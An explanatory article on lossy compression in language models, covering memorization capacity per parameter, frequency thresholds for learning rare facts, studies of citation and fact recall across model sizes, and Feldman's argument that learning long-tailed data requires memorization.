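# Which rare facts, norms and safety behaviours survive when a language model compresses its training data

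## What does it mean for a language model to compress its training data lossily?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training text, mostly web pages, books and computer code, runs to trillions of words and takes up far more space than the parameters. Training therefore amounts to lossy compression, which means storing data in too little space to reconstruct it exactly. The model keeps a few passages word for word and much more only as general rules, and it loses a great deal entirely.

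A model loses some parts of its training data more than others. Any large body of text contains some items that appear constantly and a long tail of items that each appear rarely, such as the birthplace of a minor chemist, an opinion that few people hold, or the right response to a rare danger. Whether an item in the tail survives depends on how training weights errors, how much capacity the model's parameters have, and what the item has in common with the rest of the data.

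### Prediction as compression

Developers first cut the text into tokens, each about the size of a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then applies a penalty called log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth, and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next batch of text.

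The same number is also the length of a code. A technique called arithmetic coding turns any forecaster into a compression program. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the token after it, and so on to the end of the passage. Likely tokens leave a wide slice, and pointing to a wide slice takes few binary digits. For a passage of tokens x₁ to xₙ the code length is, apart from a negligible overhead,

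L = Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is the total log-loss of the passage. A model with lower loss on a text compresses that text into fewer bits, and Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, accordingly describe ordinary language-model training as training for maximum compression.

This result is about lossless compression, though, where recovering the passage requires both the code and a copy of the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that, strictly, the total should also include the bits for the parameters. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), a test that ranks models by how well they compress fresh text, leaves them out. Someone who uses a chatbot has only the model. Nobody keeps the code that would have corrected every wrong prediction, so the parameters alone are a lossy compression of the training data.

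### Rate and distortion

Suppose a weather station reports one of four conditions each day. Half the days are sunny, a quarter are cloudy, an eighth are rainy, and an eighth bring hail. Giving every condition a two-digit binary code takes 2 bits a day. Using 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for hail takes an average of 1.75 bits a day, because the most common condition has the shortest code.

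If the line can carry only 1.5 bits a day, something has to go. The station can write 11 for both rain and hail and let the receiver read it as rain. That saves a quarter of a bit and gets one day in eight wrong: every hailstorm disappears from the record. The number of bits kept is the rate, and the error that results from keeping only those is the distortion. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory asks for the smallest rate that keeps the distortion under a given limit. (Codes that handle many days at once do somewhat better than this one.)

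Which condition to drop depends on the measure of error. If error is the number of wrong days, hail is an obvious choice. A farmer who counts damaged crops would rather merge sun and cloud. That lowers the rate to 1.25 bits and keeps every hailstorm in the record, but makes the entry wrong on a quarter of all days.

The JPEG image format discards subtle colour variations that the human eye hardly registers. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay from Princeton's artificial intelligence laboratory, Conklin argues that next-token prediction similarly determines what a language model keeps, because information is worth keeping if it helps to predict what comes next in human text. Log-loss, however, weights all tokens equally, so mispredicting a digit in a drug dose adds no more to the loss than mispredicting an equally improbable adjective in a hotel review. An item that saves *b*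 bits at each of its *n* appearances lowers the total loss by *n* × *b*. If two patterns save the same number of bits each time, one seen 10,000 times therefore lowers the loss a thousand times as much as one seen ten times. Training does not calculate these savings explicitly, but it tends to favour the patterns that save more in total.

### How much a model can hold

A model's capacity is the number of bits of information about its training data that its weights can hold. Capacity is hard to measure with ordinary prose, because a model may predict a sentence well either because it has stored that sentence or because it has learned English. Researchers therefore use invented data whose information content they know exactly.

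Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of language models by training them on sequences of random tokens. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the method in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, using sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. A model that has stored nothing about a sequence needs at least 704 bits, on average, to encode it. If the trained model needs only 200, its weights must hold the other 504. The experimenter adds up these savings over the whole training set and repeats the run with larger sets until the total stops growing, and that total is the capacity. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

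The figure for facts is lower. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to millions of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and described them in short English biographies. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information. When training showed each fact 1,000 times, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at about 2 bits of this knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When training showed each fact 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

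The newest measurement, by Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, also uses random facts, written as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". They showed the model the facts up to 40,000 times, tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and counted a run as a success only if the model recalled every triple. They argue that short training and light tuning made earlier estimates too low, and that the width a model needs (the length of its internal vectors) grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This headline result suggests a much larger capacity because it leaves out the embedding table, which holds one vector for each token. Every new person or place in their set-up had its own token, and in the largest run the table made up 99% of all parameters. With all parameters counted, the models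 stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger fact sets, very close to the 2024 figure.

At the low end, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports 0.785 bits. Its models had two layers and roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Song and Ye trained them with strong weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. Both discourage memorizing. Song and Ye counted only one label per example as stored information, and they present the result as an amount their models achieved, not as a ceiling.

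The constants differ because the experiments differ in what they count as information, how long they train, and how much the training recipe resists memorization. Tan and colleagues show how much a single measurement can change. One of their small models stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen network, stored 0.71 bits per parameter on a randomly initialised base, but 3.23 once they also trained one additional number, the overall scale of the network's output. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from this literature for well-trained models, which seems about right for rough estimates.

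A model with 8 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes; at 3.6 bits, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, the training data take up 60 terabytes, between about 17,000 and 30,000 times the model's capacity. These ratios overstate the mismatch because text is repetitive. If an excellent text predictor needed 3 bits to encode each token, the data would compress to about 5.6 terabytes, still about 1,600 times the larger capacity. Divided evenly across the training data, that capacity is about two thousandths of a bit per token.

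Facts take much less room than the prose around them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model of 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a much more pessimistic estimate from Lu and colleagues (2024), that memorizing Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement is over repetition. Lu and colleagues measured after 50 to 200 passes over the data, but Basareh and colleagues note that recall in their own tests was still improving up to 1,000 passes. No web crawl repeats rare facts that often, so a model may fail to learn an obscure fact because it has seen it too few times, before lack of space becomes the limit. Exposure and capacity both affect the threshold frequency, the share of the training data below which a model of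 a given size does not learn a fact.

### Watching a model discard information

Capacity measurements show how much a model can store, but not what training discards or when. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for this loss in a model's representations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token it reads. Representations are temporary and computed using the weights, so bits measured in them are a different quantity from the bits per parameter above.

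Their framework is the information bottleneck, a relative of rate-distortion theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. Call the preceding text X, its representation Z, and the text that follows Y. The mutual information I(X;Z), the amount that the representation reveals about the input, serves as the rate. I(Y;Z), the amount it reveals about what follows, measures how much useful information has survived. The best representation minimises

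I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z),

where β sets how much a bit about the future is worth. As a summary Conklin and colleagues use the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which approaches 1 when a representation carries nothing about the past except what helps with the future.

Neither quantity can be computed exactly for a large model, so they estimate both. They scale every vector to the same length, compare it with 100 random reference directions, and record how closely it points towards each as a set of probabilities. Averaging these probabilities over all tokens shows how widely the representations spread. They then repeat the calculation using only the positions where the current token is, for example, "river". If the "river" vectors bunch together while the vectors as a whole are spread out, the representations carry a lot of information about the current token. Grouping the vectors by the next token instead gives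 the corresponding estimate for the output.

They applied this to OLMo2 7B, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. Information about the output rose first. Then, at about the time the loss levelled off, information about the input began to fall while information about the output stayed high. Most of the training run was spent in this slow second phase. When they sorted by three or four tokens of context instead of one, both quantities fell. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar course, but the 1-billion-parameter version oscillated after the initial rise and drifted away from the bound. This suggests that a model needs a certain size, relative to its data, to compress well.

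Across 47 open models, Conklin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.76 between average scores on six benchmarks and preference information, which is how clearly a model's representations separate answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected. Closeness to optimal compression correlates less strongly with those scores, at 0.52. The researchers add that their preference data favour correct answers as well as agreeable ones, so some of the higher figure may reflect better models' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

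The estimates rest on 10,000 samples of web text, with contexts of at most 512 tokens and sorting labels of at most four. The bound is also simplified to a straight line on which each bit of information about the input gives one bit about the output, though the true frontier can lie lower. The information bottleneck account has also been disputed. In earlier work on small networks, Saxe and colleagues found that the compression phase could depend on which mathematical function the network's units used, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that networks could generalise without compressing. The OLMo2 curves are decent evidence that something like the two phases occurs in a real language model. They reveal very little about the long tail, because averages over common web text would look much the same whether or not the model had kept rare facts, such as those about the minor chemist.

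### What can happen to a rare item

A single rare item can have four broad outcomes, and code length is a convenient way to tell them apart. The model may keep the item verbatim, in which case it assigns each successive token a probability close to 1 and the passage takes almost no bits to encode.

A model can also absorb an item into a rule, and the item then survives as long as it obeys the rule. If a model has stored that Ann is Ben's sibling and has learned that siblinghood runs both ways, it doesn't have to store that Ben is Ann's. Basareh and colleagues found that models did use such regularities to manage with smaller dimensions, though only after careful tuning. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Some models learned the general method without first memorizing the training answers, even though their estimated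 capacity was more than enough to store them all. Morris and colleagues report that with real text, too, memorization of particular data declines once capacity is full and the model begins to generalize.

Exceptions are more vulnerable because a more common pattern can overwrite them. A model asked about a village that shares its name with a capital city may describe the capital. An overwritten item takes more bits to encode than one the model was never trained on, because the model assigns high probability to the wrong answer. Tan and colleagues measured an extreme case in which a small model trained on Wikipedia text, but not yet on random sequences, needed an average of 1,165 bits to encode a random sequence containing only 704 bits of information. What the model had learned about English added the other 461 bits, and an adapter had to remove that excess before any of its storage would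 register.

Finally, the model may lose the item entirely. It then has only general expectations, such as a plausible range of birth years for a chemist, and encoding the true year takes as many bits as it would for a chemist who never appeared in the training data.

"Survival" is ambiguous, and studies of it often measure different things. An item is *stored* if someone can recover it from the weights by some means, such as measuring the code length of the original passage or prompting the model with its opening words. It is *available* if the model produces it when asked, and it is the *default* if the model produces it without being asked. Allen-Zhu and Li found that facts can be stored but not available. When each invented person had only one biography, always in the same wording, models could memorize the text word for word but answer almost no questions about the facts in it. Training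 on varied wordings of the same facts removed the problem.

A model may also be able to write a passable defence of an unpopular view on request but never volunteer one. Much of this depends on post-training, the training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards that turns a base model, trained only on general text, into an assistant. Conklin's essay describes post-training as changing what counts as distortion, so that the model discards information useful only for continuing raw text. The measurements in *Learning Is Forgetting* support a milder claim. Post-trained Llama models carried more preference information than their base versions, Gemma models did so consistently only in the newest release, and the amount of information about the input hardly changed. Post-training can evidently give a model a new default without erasing most of the information it already held.

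### Rare in the corpus, common in its context

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so counting how often something appears in the whole corpus can mislead. Suppose post-training data contains 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of which include a harmful request, and the assistant refuses in 950 of those and nowhere else. Refusals then make up less than 1% of all replies. If a model could not distinguish harmful requests from others, its best option would be to give a refusal that same small probability every time, and encoding each refusal would take 6.7 bits. A model that can distinguish them gives a refusal a probability of 95% after a harmful request, which reduces this to 0.07 bits.

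The chemist's birthplace is rare in the corpus, and so is the chemist's name, which is the context where the model needs it. Nothing the model learns about other chemists supplies the answer, so it must store this fact separately. But the 950 refusals share a single rule, "after a request like this, decline", and each of them strengthens it.

An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests how much a recognisable context can help a model store even facts. They mixed useful biographies with junk text so that only one training token in eight was useful, and showed each useful fact 100 times. The models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, but by only a factor of 2 when the same special token was put in front of every useful passage. The useful text was still as rare in the corpus, but the models learned without instruction to store what followed the token. Domain names are a natural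 marker of this kind for web pages. Harmful requests have no such marker, so a model has to recognise them from their content and applies the refusal rule only to those it recognises.

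## How often must a fact appear before a model can recall it?

Most research on this question builds on two studies from 2022. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted, for each factual question, the training documents that mentioned both the people, places or things named in the question and those named in its answer. The more such documents there were, the more often a model answered correctly. Larger models did better on questions with few such documents, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on them.

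Counting documents requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. Alex Mallen and colleagues therefore built PopQA for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). It contains about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata entries, each with a popularity score based on monthly views of the matching Wikipedia page. Page views are a crude substitute for document counts, but researchers can use them without seeing a model's training data. The models they tested answered reliably only about popular subjects.

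Researchers have since repeated the counts on open corpora. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small open models trained on filtered web text, and found that accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with how often a person or thing appears under any name, and also with how often the particular name in the question appears. A model might therefore have learned about our minor chemist under her married name and still fail a question that uses her maiden name.

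In all these studies, average accuracy rises gradually with frequency. This could be because each fact becomes steadily easier to recall as it becomes more common, or because each fact has its own sharp threshold and averaging over thousands of facts smooths out the jumps. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that control how often each fact appears.

### Invented people in real web text

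In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. Each biography gives five facts, all drawn at random, so nothing else in the data helps to predict them. Whenever a biography comes up in training, its five sentences appear in a new order, each in one of five wordings. Gu and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of these biographies and ordinary web text. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer, which random guessing would get right 0.44% of the time.

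The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the training tokens. At a fixed ratio, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a critical size recall rose quickly past 60%. Raising the ratio had the same effect on a model of fixed size. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, scored 0.8% at a ratio of 0.25, 7% at 0.3, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and jumped to 80% at 0.4.

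The larger model had enough capacity for all the biographies, but at a ratio of 0.3 it stored practically none of them. The five facts about a person contain about 46 bits, so 1.28 million biographies contain about 58 million bits, excluding names. At 2 bits per parameter, the model's 410 million parameters can hold 820 million bits, about 14 times as much.

At a ratio of 0.2, recall stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained the models for much longer. They trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long, until each had appeared about 200 times. Gu and colleagues also measured how much training the smaller model needed to reach a given accuracy. At ratios above 0.4, the amount grew linearly with the inverse of the ratio, as expected if only the number of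 exposures mattered. At lower ratios, it grew much faster. At 0.25, the model needed more than twice as much training as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios had predicted.

Skills can show the same jumps as facts. When Gu and colleagues hid examples of a small skill in a mathematics corpus, such as calculating the slope between two points, models again went from failure to competence at a critical model size or mixing ratio. In one version, a 70-million-parameter model learned to pick the largest of 30 numbers with 60% accuracy on new lists after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples. These were far too few to cover the possible inputs, so the model could not have memorized them all. A general rule can therefore have a threshold even though the model doesn't need to store it case by case.

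### What a stored bit is worth

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by how training allocates a model's limited capacity. Training lowers the loss most by using each bit of capacity where it reduces the loss most, much like filling a knapsack that has a weight limit with the items worth most per kilogram.

A fact's exposure frequency *f* is the share of training positions at which the model has to predict the answer, however it is phrased. Storing one bit about the answer lowers the loss by one bit at each of those positions, so the average loss per token falls by *f* bits. Each further bit lowers it by another *f* bits until the model has stored the whole answer.

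Web text behaves differently because its patterns vary so much in usefulness. The first bits of capacity go to very common patterns, later ones to patterns that help less and less. Measurements of real models suggest that the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* roughly as a power law,

L(M) = C + A · M^(−a),

where *C* is the loss that no amount of capacity would remove, *A* is a constant, and *a* is an exponent between 0 and 1. The value of one more bit is the rate at which this loss falls, which is

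a · A · M^(−(a+1)).

A model that uses its capacity well stores the fact only if *f* is larger than that. (Strictly, the web text should be weighted by its own share of the data, which is close to 1 when the facts are a small part of the mixture.) The constants do not depend on the size of the model, so the threshold frequency follows

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(a+1).

The rule also explains why recall appears suddenly. Every invented person in a training set is equally common, so all of them cross the threshold together. Below it, each bit of capacity saves more when used for web text than for a biography, so the best policy is to store no biographies. Once the model is large enough that another bit of web text is worth less than *f*, all additional capacity goes to the biographies until they are complete. Storing 58 million bits takes only about 29 million more parameters, so in theory a model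 of around 410 million parameters that recalls none of the people could recall all of them after growing by 7%.

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues split 10,000 invented people into 100 groups that appeared in the training data at very different frequencies, and found the first group on which each model's recall dropped below 80%. This threshold frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15. They separately fitted the loss on web text and got *a* = 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. That is close to the measured value, considering that the prediction used only web text.

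With these exponents, a model ten times larger has a threshold 14 to 19 times lower. A fact half as common as another requires a model 1.7 to 1.8 times larger, and a fact a thousand times rarer requires a model roughly 220 to 400 times larger. This makes the discouraging estimate by Kandpal and colleagues less surprising, because the long tail spans many factors of ten in frequency and each tenfold drop requires a model nearly ten times larger.

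The evidence on real facts is less precise. For each model in three open families, Gu and colleagues found the lowest popularity above which it answered 60% of PopQA questions correctly. This threshold fell with model size roughly as a power law, but at different rates in different families. They then fitted a curve to all 30 of the models they examined and used it to estimate GPT-4's size from its threshold. The estimate was 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The trend is clear enough, but that interval is too wide for the estimate to be much use as a measurement.

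The derivation assumes that the model is fully trained and has found the best allocation of its capacity, and that the facts share no information with the web text. The facts in real datasets vary widely in frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues accept that a mixed source such as Wikipedia may therefore show no visible jump, but argue that the threshold still applies to each fact separately. If they're right, averaging over many facts, each with its own sharp threshold, would produce the gradual curves that Kandpal and colleagues found.

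### Why thousands of appearances can fail

The allocation rule describes where training should end up, but it doesn't explain how a model can be trained on a biography 3,000 times without learning it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that each rare example changes the weights a little, but the training steps that follow, on common text, overwrite the change before the next rare example arrives.

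They worked this out first in a simplified network that had to learn 32 small mathematical tasks of unequal frequency. They proved that the best network of a given width keeps features in order of utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to solving it. A rare feature lasts only if its utility exceeds that of the least useful common feature the network has room for. This condition has the same form as the one Gu and colleagues derived by a different method. Wider networks help because they have room for features of lower utility, and because training on the common tasks stops changing the weights once the network has learned those tasks well.

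Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each of these batches but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving.

They then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on real text, adding a task that could not have occurred there naturally, which was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens. Only the larger models learned it at low frequencies. One example in every batch also worked better than 100 examples in every hundredth batch, although the totals were equal. Exposure frequency therefore cannot be all that matters, and the formula of Gu and colleagues has no term for spacing. At least in a small model, a fact repeated a hundred times in one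 burst of news coverage may well be learned less well than one that appears steadily.

Some kinds of rare content can be learned well even when they make up a smaller share of the data. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small models had learned rare words. It took pairs of sentences, such as one about a cat sleeping on a mat and one about a boat sailing on the sea, and swapped a noun between them. A model passes if it assigns the original sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones. Performance fell steeply as words became rarer, more so in tests of meaning than in tests of grammatical agreement. But when words appeared the same number of times in both corpora, models learned them better from 100 million words of text than from 10 million, where their share was ten times higher.

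The most likely explanation is that using a word correctly depends on what else the model has learned. A model trained on more text understands related concepts better, so it learns more from each sentence that contains the rare word. This broader knowledge doesn't help it learn a randomly chosen birth date. The threshold rule therefore fits isolated facts best and becomes less reliable the more a rare item has in common with the rest of the data.

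Further training on rare facts can do little to improve a model's recall of them. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines existing models given additional training on documents about particular entities. Entities that had been rare in the original training data showed little or no improvement, and some never registered in any model. In one run of 100 passes over the documents, the loss fell steadily, but recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning the facts. The experiments used small adapters, so fuller training might still work.

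### Recalling more by training on less

If a fact needs a minimum share of the data, a developer who cannot give a set of facts more space can leave some out to raise the share of each one that remains. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model. The table below combines these runs with the earlier ones, all 32 billion tokens long. Its recall column appears to count all 1.28 million people, including those left out, so keeping a quarter of them limits the score to 25%. The numbers of appearances are calculated from Gu and colleagues' figure of about 100 per biography for 320,000 people at a ratio of 0.1.

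| People in the training data | Mixing ratio | Appearances per biography | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4% |
| 1.28 million | 0.3 | 75 | 0.5% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 0.2 | 89 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 0.2 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 23.5% |
| 1.28 million | 0.4 | 100 | 80% |

Removing 44% of the people raised recall from chance to nearly 40%, while removing 37.5% barely raised it. In runs of this length (32 billion tokens), the threshold lies between 80 and 89 appearances, however the developer reaches it. The threshold doesn't hold for longer runs. When Gu and colleagues kept all 1.28 million people at a ratio of 0.2 and trained for four times as long, on 128 billion tokens, the model recalled practically no one, even though each biography appeared 200 times.

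The model certainly won't learn facts about the people who are left out, but at that ratio it wouldn't have learned them anyway, nor the facts about everyone else. Including a little about everybody can therefore be the worst option for a small model. Leaving people out also means that someone must choose whose facts to keep, or select them at random.

Restating facts compactly lets a model see each one more often without dropping any from the training data. For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model with this text as a tenth of the data. Using a random half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. They also tried keeping every biography and adding one-line records containing only a name, a birth date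 and an occupation. These records are much shorter than paragraphs, so the same tenth of the data could mention each fact more often. Records amounting to 10% of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of each fact and quadrupled the number learned. At 30%, frequency roughly tripled and the number learned rose 20-fold. Tripling the frequency can have such a large effect because many facts reach the frequency needed for recall at once. General benchmark scores dropped by about 1.8 points, compared with 1.6 points when the model trained on the biographies without any records.

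Compact records probably work best when added to ordinary prose. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated sentence with training on varied restatements and questions about the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence did much worse on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another.

### Scholarly references in 38 models

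Controlled experiments of this kind have used models with at most a few billion parameters. To study larger models, Smith, Shock and colleagues (*Predictable Confabulations*, 2026) asked 38 of them to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with public databases, and another model judged whether the reference was relevant. This produced 8,913 scored references.

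For the main analysis Smith and colleagues used 16 models of known size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Quality stays near zero for small models and obscure topics, rises with model size and topic frequency, and then levels off. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency another 18%. Much of the remaining 40% reflects differences in training, since the quality scores of equal-sized models differed by up to 0.23.

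Even large models score lower on rare topics than on common ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations from models with at most 405 billion parameters.

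The number of publications is a weak proxy for exposure. In the formula, a tenfold increase in model size compensates for a topic having about 1,600 times fewer publications, but the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest it compensates for only 14 to 19 times less exposure. Both could be right if a typical reference's exposure grows much more slowly than the number of publications in its field, roughly as that number to the power 0.4. Smith and colleagues themselves assume slower growth, because a new paper tends to add new facts instead of repeating old ones. A large field also contains more famous papers, and the models could choose which ten to list.

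The citation counts of individual papers are more convincing because they come closer to measuring how often a reference appears in print. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled less-cited papers. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, which is a reason for some caution. The other four compared the service's verdicts with human ratings and found that they agreed 94% of the time and that the service never accepted a fabricated reference.

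### Rare facts in the largest models

Frontier models still miss most of the rarest facts tested. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* sorts about 1,300 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and reports results for 201 models released up to mid-2026. The hardest tier includes questions about computer scientists whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. The best models answered 22% to 28% of the questions in that tier, and the median model answered about 8%. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of those in the second-hardest tier.

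Across models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the overall score. At a fixed size, newer models gained only 0.13 points a month, which was not significantly different from zero. The pace of improvement on reasoning tests would have implied a gain of 1.29 points a month. Developers have learned to make small models reason much better without getting them to recall many more rare facts. This fits the idea that size largely sets the threshold for recall.

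These scores understate what some models have stored. Declining to answer earns no credit, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62%, well below the older Opus 4.6 at 74%, apparently because it declined more often. The hardest tier is also difficult by design, because it consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model, had failed.

A model may have stored some of the facts it fails to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it in the original article. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this test, but they failed to recall between a quarter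 and a third of them directly.

Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. The absolute figures depend on uneven standards, because a fact counted as stored after one success in context but as known only if the model succeeded on all four questions. The gap between popular and rare facts is more reliable, since both groups faced the same tests. There seems to be one threshold for storing a fact in the weights and a higher one for recalling it on request.

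This is consistent with the poor scores on obscure computer scientists. Developers value Wikipedia and probably train on all of it, including little-read articles, and most facts in those articles evidently appear often enough for the largest models to store them. Smaller models still fail to store many of them. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the same facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%.

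A model recalls more of what it has stored when it reasons before answering. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11. Across the models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. It helped with only 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test.

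## Why do models memorize some text they saw only once or a few times?

Gu and colleagues found that a small model could train on an invented biography thousands of times without learning it. Yet language models can recite some passages that appeared in their training data five times or fewer. One explanation comes from a theory about classifiers, in which a learner that ignores rare examples loses accuracy on new cases.

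### When a single example is all the evidence

Image and text classifiers often label 95% to 100% of their training examples correctly but only 50% to 80% of new ones. They even fit mislabelled examples, which no general rule could predict. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that learning from many kinds of data requires this kind of memorization, contrary to the usual view that good training should suppress it.

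He assumes that each class is a mixture of many distinct subgroups. Photographs labelled "bird", for instance, include many species, seen from many angles, in flight or half hidden by leaves. A few subgroups are common and many are rare. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each one is, and it can't reliably label members of a subgroup until it has seen one. Fitting that one example then helps it label others in the same subgroup.

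Suppose a dataset of *n* photographs contains exactly one picture of a heron in fog. Such pictures may make up about one in *n* of all photographs, in which case new ones will probably appear. Or this one may be an outlier of a kind that will almost never recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to fit the outliers too if it is to fit the useful rare examples.

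Feldman proved that a learner's expected error is at least

optimal error + τ₁ × (expected number of examples seen once that the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the frequency to expect of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in *n* examples:

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(n−1)].

Here α is a subgroup's true frequency, and E is the average over the frequencies that subgroups can have. The formula is a weighted average of α that gives the most weight to the frequencies most likely to produce a single appearance.

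Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are then the only one from their subgroup. Each of these subgroups has an expected frequency, τ₁, of about 0.47/50,000, so together they account for about 8% of new cases. With ten equally common classes, a learner that ignored all 8,500 examples would still guess a tenth of those cases correctly, so its error would rise by about 7 percentage points. The best possible error is about 15%, so this is an increase of nearly half.

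Not memorizing barely reduces accuracy if few subgroups have frequencies near one in *n*, so the argument applies only to long-tailed data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

### What removing memorized images costs

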